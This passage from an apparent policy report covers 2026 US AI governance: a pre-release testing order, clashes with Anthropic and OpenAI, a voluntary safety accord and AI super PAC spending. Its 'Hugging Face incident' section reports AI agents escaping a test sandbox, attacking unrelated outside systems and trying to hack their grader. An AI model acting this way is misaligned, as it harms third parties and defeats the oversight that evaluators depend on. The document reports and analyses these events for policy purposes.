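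To reassure the industry, the White House ruled out using the testing provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The leaked draft had contained the same clause, but fear of licensing still helped to stop the first signing. The White House gave up very little by including the clause. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, and the order did not rely on one. The disclaimer covers only one section of the order, and another clause preserves every power that agencies have under existing law. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

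The table compares the order with Biden's.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | Compulsory reporting | Voluntary |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | No specific statute |
| Models covered | Published thresholds of computing power | Classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Dangers in view | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
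| What the government receives | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model itself for up to 30 days |
| Say over early users | None | Shared with the developer |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Trump's order is not binding, but it goes further than Biden's did by calling for officials to help decide who can use a new model first. Biden's reporting rules gave them no such role. Companies could also work out for themselves whether Biden's rules applied to them, whereas under Trump's order they have to ask officials.

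### The order in practice

The 12 June export order against Anthropic came before the agencies had built any of this. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others to look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. Fable was still shut down three days after its release.

The episode ended with closer cooperation. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and agreed that both versions were extremely strong. The company promised officials early access to its most important new models and their safeguards. It also offered staff to work alongside government evaluators, a large allocation of computing power for government research, and participation in the clearinghouse. The June order had asked only for early access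 to the models, not the safeguards, and for participation in the clearinghouse.

OpenAI went through a milder version two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company limited its new model to around 20 customers whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people defending computer networks. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, said officials were improvising because they had earlier dismissed the risks and so had not prepared or had enough experts. PYMNTS quotes him calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

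The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), about two weeks after the deadline. The White House told CyberScoop that it was already receiving reports of flaws and deciding which patches were most urgent. Banks worried about the Treasury's role, because it had promised to keep the results of their security scans private and away from regulators but now helped run a body meant to share such findings across the government. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, warned in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* that banks might hand over highly sensitive information without knowing who would see it or how it could be used. Banks with that worry may withhold the most important flaws, and the clearinghouse has no power to demand them.

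The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework on time, but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers are to keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees can use it and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these models gives a realistic picture of what the public will get, but does little about the risks of an unfinished model that a company is already using internally.

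The framework excludes open-weight models. This fits the administration's support for them in the 2025 Action Plan, but it is an odd choice for a security measure. Early review would be more useful for open models because no company can recall one after release, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable within hours. The best argument for the exemption is that Chinese companies would keep publishing open models without US review.

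Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August briefing agreed to the arrangement, while smaller labs complained about not being informed. After the June order, officials had also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models it covered and whether companies could share them with other governments.

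Some of this secrecy makes sense. If the NSA published its benchmark, developers could train models to score below the threshold, and adversaries would learn which attacks worried the agency most. But officials could explain how they choose trusted partners, or how a company can contest a decision, without revealing any test questions.

Anthropic kept widening access to Mythos. On the day Trump signed the order, it announced an expansion from roughly 50 organisations to 200. On 6 October it opened a three-tier programme through which security teams can apply to use its most capable models with fewer restrictions.

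### A change of course, a light touch or a disguised licence

In early May, Platformer described a real reversal: the administration had mocked talk of AI safety in Paris but was now reviving the Biden-era pre-release review it had dismissed, and a growing number of its officials shared fears that Sacks had attributed to a "doomer industrial complex". The cancelled signing made that assessment look premature. CSIS concluded from the final order that "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, still ran AI policy. Its strongest evidence was that five leading developers had already agreed to pre-release testing, so the order mostly brought more agencies into an existing practice. CSIS also noted that the White House chief of staff had a role in the testing provisions, and suggested that political judgment might count for more than technical expertise.

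Others worried that the order gave the government too much influence. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting officials help choose trusted partners allowed for "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The James Madison Institute, which also favours free markets, argued more broadly that if a lab needs government approval to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions, starting with reasonable ones about hacking and ending with ones about what a model may tell its users.

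After the summer's events, the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly argued that a series of steps had together created a licensing regime, though no single step had done so. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost the use of its best models, so it is hard to call the delay entirely voluntary. The article gave the hypothetical example that officials operating under secret rules could give the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

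CSIS was right about the text of the order, but the Center for American Progress was closer to the truth about how the government behaved in June and July. Anthropic's refusal to pause had led to a formal order, while OpenAI agreed to a limited release and got clearance in 12 days. Other developers could conclude that it was better to cooperate than to refuse. But two cases in one month are weak evidence of a permanent system, and officials soon cleared both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 for general release. There is no public evidence that officials used either case to demand changes in a model's political views, though the secrecy would make such a demand hard to detect.

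The outcome was better for the safety movement than anything it had won from this administration in 2025, but well short of what it wanted. The government now examined some frontier models before their public release, and senior officials no longer dismissed the idea. But the new benchmark covered only hacking, and the public could not see the rules or, for the time being, CAISI's findings.

The obvious alternative was a statute. The Center for American Progress wanted Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and cited the FRONTIER Act as an early attempt. Anthropic also called for binding rules that applied equally to every frontier developer. A licensing law would at least have to specify the standard companies must meet and how they could appeal. Anthropic knew neither of these when it switched off Fable in June.

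## The 2026 calls to slow AI development and the White House's answer

Trump's June order dealt with the release of finished models. From July 2026, people inside the AI companies asked the government to help slow the development of new ones, and in September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI made the same case in public. Trump called it a conspiracy, then two weeks later signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six technology companies. Those companies delayed some of their work that autumn, but as of early December no federal law required them to.

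### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into outside systems, including some at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic later reported several cases in which its models had reached real third-party systems during tests, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

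In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the OpenAI agents as a swarm that behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". By his account, they attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

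It matters a good deal for policy whether the year's hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from negligence across the industry, though Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, leaves the question open and considers the difference irrelevant. If the main fault was badly sealed test environments, companies can seal them better and continue at the same speed. If agents look for ways to cheat whenever they can, containing them gets harder with each new model. The incident seems to involve both problems, since better isolation might have contained the agents, but nobody had told them to target the grader.

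Mythos had given the movement an example of a dangerous ability, and the Hugging Face breach gave it a small but real case of loss of control. Until then, safety researchers had relied mostly on theory and laboratory tests to argue that loss of control was a risk. The breach also got the attention of politicians who had shown little interest in the theory. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had fought the moratorium on state AI laws, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

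### The employees' letter

At the end of July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Amodei. The statement, which Clark prints in *Import AI 467*, cites the companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research. It warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

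The 2023 pause letter had demanded an immediate halt of at least six months. The employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, in case people later decided to use them. They explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, calls this a collective action problem because a lab might gladly slow down if its rivals did too, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground without much reducing the risk.

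Evidence on the letter's premise was mixed that summer. Clark describes an experiment in which an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The researchers who wrote the papers graded its attempts and rejected both, finding competent engineering but no new contribution. Around the same time, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Models were better at answering hard questions than at choosing good questions to work on. But it takes time to build and agree on ways to verify a slowdown, so the employees had reason to ask before AI research was fully automated.

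### What Amodei asked for

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over his fears about AI and made them public. He told the Associated Press that companies were building a mind at or above human level "without understanding what it wants" (*Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). He called for international rules and for the United States and China to slow down together. Alberto credits Coxon's resignation with bringing safety worries into the mainstream.

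Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. His two reasons for slowing down were the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, which then help build still better ones. He thought this process had been driving much faster progress since roughly the summer and could outrun people's ability to control the results.

He did not ask for a halt to training. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. His plan had three steps:

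1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, the same kind of continuing access that employees have. The team checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to it immediately, whatever its rivals did.
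2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He wanted the companies to start setting standards voluntarily while legislators worked on laws, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

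Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one might behave. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed that even one or two extra years of work on making models safe could greatly reduce the risk. This is a better argument than the 2023 letter offered, because it includes a use for the time. The time is only valuable if companies spend it on safety research, so the plan depends heavily on the embedded evaluators.

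### Who agreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. He also told Fortune that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's concerns. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he still thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

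Musk's version would not address most of Amodei's worries. A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, so a ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it.

Other industry leaders had played down fears of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). They included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need.

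A different objection came from outside the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not want AI companies to police themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown agreed among the leading companies might well help preserve that lead. This is a serious problem for voluntary coordination, where the companies would set the pace themselves, but less so for Amodei's first step, which lets outsiders in and which he wanted governments to make compulsory.

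### Trump, Johnson and Sacks

On 13 September, reporters asked Trump about the warnings at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that "negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, but allowed that "we can put guardrails". The next day, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he wrote on Truth Social that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" and that only China was happy about it. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

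Trump also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He had shown that power in June, when the Commerce Department's export order led Anthropic to shut off two models. But officials had to improvise that order, and criminal law mostly applies after someone has done harm. Neither sets tests that a model must pass before a company trains a more powerful one.

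House Speaker Mike Johnson was milder. He accepted that AI needed "some guardrails, some safety measures" but opposed a moratorium, and told CNN that the country would lose the race to China if Congress rushed into an emergency session. He wanted technology companies to lead on safety, and proposed "one big meeting" to work out what to do. ABC News reported that JD Vance also urged caution.

David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told the executives to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that he could not see what they saw in their labs, and would support them if unreleased models had frightened them into it. But he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also doubted that their motives were purely altruistic, since a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack could face enormous product liability claims.

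Sacks had a point that the companies did not need permission to slow down. No law stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from delaying a model, and both soon did. His answer works less well for the industry as a whole. He told the executives that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it, the Associated Press reported, but American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. On 18 September, five days after he posted, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in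 November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Public statements of support are weak evidence of a secret bargain, but the suit still gave company lawyers a reason to be wary of the coordination that Sacks had recommended. The government could have reduced the legal risk. In October, Axios reported a view in Washington that the executives had become a liability to their own cause.

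### Democrats and the proposal for a ban

Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, used the executives' warnings to call for "decisive action now so that we can slow down" development. Like Johnson, he offered no concrete steps. Some doubts about Congress came from its own members. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked Associated Press reporters whether Congress had passed a budget and, if not, why anyone would expect it to deal with AI.

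Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a more drastic measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders argued that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say they cannot control, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

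The case for a ban follows from the companies' own statements that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. If that is true, an auditor cannot certify that one is safe. In principle, a ban would also leave existing AI tools alone. But the ban would be hard to define, because superintelligence describes what a finished system can do, and officials would have to recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded. In practice they would need to limit something they can measure earlier, such as computing power or test scores, and any such limit could be too high or too low. It is also unclear whether other countries would respect a similar ban.

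### The White House accord

The meeting Johnson wanted took place at the White House on 29 September. The day before, OpenAI had held back its planned Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet safety standards in internal testing, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. On the morning of the meeting, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. By the afternoon he had signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

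Six executives signed it with him: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk and Huang. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. The lack of a Microsoft signature leaves a gap in the accord, because the company was one of the five developers that had agreed to government testing before the June order.

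The signatories promised four layers of control inside each company:

1. **Technical controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during both training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that models do not hack into other systems in unintended ways, the fault that the Hugging Face incident had exposed.
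2. **An internal team.** A separate team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal team and the outside reviewers, and make sure that the company acts on them.

On paper this goes further than California's SB 53, which requires no outside audit. The chain is also sensibly designed, because engineers under pressure to release a model do not have the final word on whether it is safe, and bad news can reach the board without going through the chief executive.

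The accord is weak because nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no penalties or timeline. Business Standard adds that it names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a friendly auditor and an easy test. The table compares the accord with the FRONTIER Act.

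| | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, July version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, if Congress passed it |
| Developers covered | Those that sign | All above set thresholds, with heavier duties for larger ones |
| Outside review | An auditor or evaluator, with no common test | Annual audits for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed body for the largest |
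| Official power to stop a dangerous model | None | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict it |
| Penalties | None | Up to $1 million a day for most violations |

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but outside reviewers are supposed to do the checking. Trump's and Musk's descriptions of the arrangement don't fit the text very well. Trump thought the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses were at stake. Musk called it "grading each other's homework", which he considered better than each company grading only its own. If the standards stay private or vague, rivals will find it hard to police each other.

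The signatories left open the possibility of binding safety rules. "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," they wrote, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump signed the document on the same day that he ruled out limits on AI. Afterwards, Amodei repeated Trump's line that whoever wins AI wins, then said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

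### A new name and a new force

Trump had told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would stop using the term "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stan (2026), in *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*, reports that Trump also rejected global control of the technology. An executive order on 29 September made the change of term official, directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allows and not to acknowledge the old term.

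For now, only the vocabulary has changed. The order's text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* defines super intelligence as whatever an existing statute calls artificial intelligence, which includes very ordinary software. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Safety researchers use "superintelligence" for something far more powerful than any existing system. The new usage makes their position harder to explain, because people who learned the word from the government could mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on AI.

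Trump also said he would name an AI czar within days and was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" with four leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would be the czar. The others were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for blacklisting Anthropic; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director.

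The force's job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, which is different from overseeing safety. Stan points out that the force has no budget or legal authority. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said in MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* that nobody yet knew whether the new role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models. Clayton had already rejected a pause. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that no American should think a pause is a good strategy while other countries continue to develop AI.

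The members do have power through their other jobs. Ferguson's commission was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had escaped their test environments. An investigation could establish facts the companies would rather keep quiet. Including METR is riskier, because the accord depends on outside evaluators, and other groups may be less willing to evaluate if doing so can lead to a federal inquiry into them.

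### The companies return in November

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, the leading labs asked for limits again. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still considered a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous training or releases. He no longer thought voluntary commitments were enough, writing that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*).

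The speed limit was the newest idea. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, which would give evaluators time to look for hidden faults before they spread to the next model. The wait would also limit a company to about six rounds a year at 60 days, or four at 90 days, even if training took no time. That is still very fast, so the rule would prevent a runaway process without slowing ordinary progress much. Enforcing it would be difficult without someone inside the company, since using a model for research leaves no public trace.

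In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman instead proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grows. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI sees a need for limits even on a perfectly aligned system, because people might be unable to control one that is far beyond their understanding.

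OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. In general, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct words. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ.

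Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in the Biden order and SB 53 because it measures the trained model rather than the resources used to train it. But the result depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into units, so the labs would need a shared standard. Later training and better tools can also make a model much more dangerous without improving its prediction of ordinary text. These limitations are good reasons to use other tests as well, and OpenAI presented perplexity only as the most promising starting point.

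### The delays and Sacks's reply

By then both companies had delayed some of their own work. NDTV Profit reported that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen cite a late November Axios report that many employees at both companies believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

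These delays show that the companies were willing to give something up, which counts against the theory that the warnings were only marketing. They also show the limits of acting alone. Six weeks is a small fraction of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for. OpenAI complained that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, the same problem the employees had described in July. A company can also end its own pause whenever a competitor gets too close.

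Sacks called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, especially if each sells a single family of models, but that such rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are building. Vance had argued similarly in Paris about compliance costs. A law can address both objections by exempting smaller developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

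Sacks's positions in September and November were consistent. He was happy for companies to slow down voluntarily but opposed forcing them to. He and Amodei therefore disagree about whether voluntary restraint can hold, and the accord offered little evidence that it could. By early December, eleven weeks after the first essay, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement".

### Plans for the next Congress

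The Democrats, who won control of the next Congress in November, said they would put safeguards ahead of innovation. In early December, the Associated Press listed their leading ideas: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports, and transparency rules for high-risk models. Some members also wanted certain companies to keep a "kill switch" that could stop their systems after a breach. Most of these proposals resembled provisions in SB 1047 or the FRONTIER Act. Sanders went further and said Congress should treat AI development as a national emergency.

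They had not settled on a bill. Members still disagreed about whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI and whether federal rules should override state ones, the question that had held up the FRONTIER Act. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers child protection, electricity costs and intellectual property. Such a bill might win Trump's signature, but the framework barely addresses loss of control, so the bill could leave out most of what the movement wants.

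If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both chambers required to override him. Some Republicans had already joined Democrats in proposing to slow AI development. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, expected many more to follow. His group had just started a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier development. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, was more hopeful than a year earlier and saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Compulsory audits look like the easiest place to start, since Amodei has called for a law requiring them and Trump has already signed a document that recommends voluntary ones.

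## Money, voters and the 2026 midterm elections

At the start of 2025 the AI safety movement could advise politicians but had few ways to reward or punish them. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, traced this to how the movement had won its early victories. In 2023 few politicians knew much about AI, and many were glad to meet a leading scientist who could explain it and warn them about it. After several such meetings, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, set up an AI safety institute and hosted the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject, and an aide could find out in one search which side an expert had taken on SB 1047.

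Leicht saw three other ways to influence politicians, and the movement lacked all of them. Voters told pollsters they favoured safety rules but did not rank them among their priorities. Neither party had adopted the cause, so Republicans punished it as a Democratic project while Democrats hardly objected to JD Vance's speech in Paris. Its proposals were also too politically risky to pass quietly while the parties fought about other things.

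The movement then sought political influence. In late 2025 two former members of Congress, Brad Carson (an Oklahoma Democrat at Americans for Responsible Innovation) and Chris Stewart (a Utah Republican), started a network called Public First to spend money on elections. The movement also had possible allies among the conservatives who had helped to defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies urging Trump to listen to child-safety groups, religious Americans and workers. In June 2026 two unions, one of schoolteachers and one of university professors, joined AI company employees in funding a new super PAC called Guardrails Alliance.

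Leicht had warned against alliances of this kind because he feared "poisoned wins" alongside partners such as environmentalists opposed to data centres or businesses trying to protect themselves from automation. Opponents could then blame the movement for every badly drafted clause in a broad AI bill, and for obstructing progress when the jobs disappeared anyway. He wanted the movement to save its political capital for laws that would change what the leading developers do. Allies who want fewer data centres may also be satisfied with a law that does not change how frontier models are tested.

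### The two super PAC networks

Public First was a response to Leading the Future, which investors and technology executives had launched in August 2025 to elect candidates who favoured light regulation. Carson called the rival network "the forcing function" for his own. The table combines details from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) with fundraising totals from *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026).

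| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit arm |
| Raised by September 2026 | $125 million | $80 million |
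| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Aim | One light national rulebook that overrides state laws | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties |

Both networks also have nonprofit arms that can keep donors' names secret. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the nonprofit it gave millions to from spending that money on elections. Such a restriction has limited effect, since money for a group's other work frees other donations for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to Public First.

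Leading the Future copied its plan from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a progressive running for the Senate in California, and $40 million helping Bernie Moreno unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Their candidates won 52 of the 61 races in which they spent at least $100,000. They attacked a few critics heavily and supported allies in both parties, which gave other politicians a reason not to oppose the industry. Vlasto worked for both Fairshake and Leading the Future, and Andreessen and Horowitz were major donors to both.

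Weigel pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so politicians who gave in to Fairshake annoyed hardly anyone. But anger at AI was growing in both parties, and a candidate might gain from the AI industry's attacks.

The networks' advertisements seldom mentioned AI, partly because voters cared more about prices and immigration than about AI policy. American Mission promoted Chris Gober, a lawyer running for the House in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Public First's Republican arm used a compliment from Trump to promote Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). The networks aimed their AI message at other politicians, who knew where the money came from. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the spending as partly a way of "sending a signal to other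 politicians". But a candidate who wins on other issues has no mandate to regulate AI or to leave it unregulated.

By July, according to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and two had yet to face voters, while Public First had won 10 of its 11 races. Most of the candidates were incumbents, who usually win, so these results are weak evidence of the money's effect.

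### The Bores primary

Public First's only defeat came in its biggest fight, the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat of retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose one of the candidates, Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores was polling in single digits at the time, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

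Think Big attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from ICE, the federal immigration agency. Bores replied that he had left because of that work, and that a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future. Later advertisements brought up an old donation from the super PAC of Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted crypto fraudster. Public First, which did not usually talk about AI, this time presented Bores as a computer engineer who had seen its dangers and written a law to deal with them.

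Groups on the safety side spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Estimates of Public First's share range from $12 million to $15 million. Allied groups, including Dream NYC, supplied the rest. Dream NYC's biggest backers were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee who both work on safety.

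Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came a close second in a field of five. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you". He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres.

Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because the race had shown how much money the safety side could raise. Calvin argued that politicians had feared Leading the Future before the race, but that few still did afterwards. Kovacevich thought the two were making excuses for an embarrassing loss. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, thought Leading the Future might have done better to support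 Bores, since Lasher could be worse for the industry.

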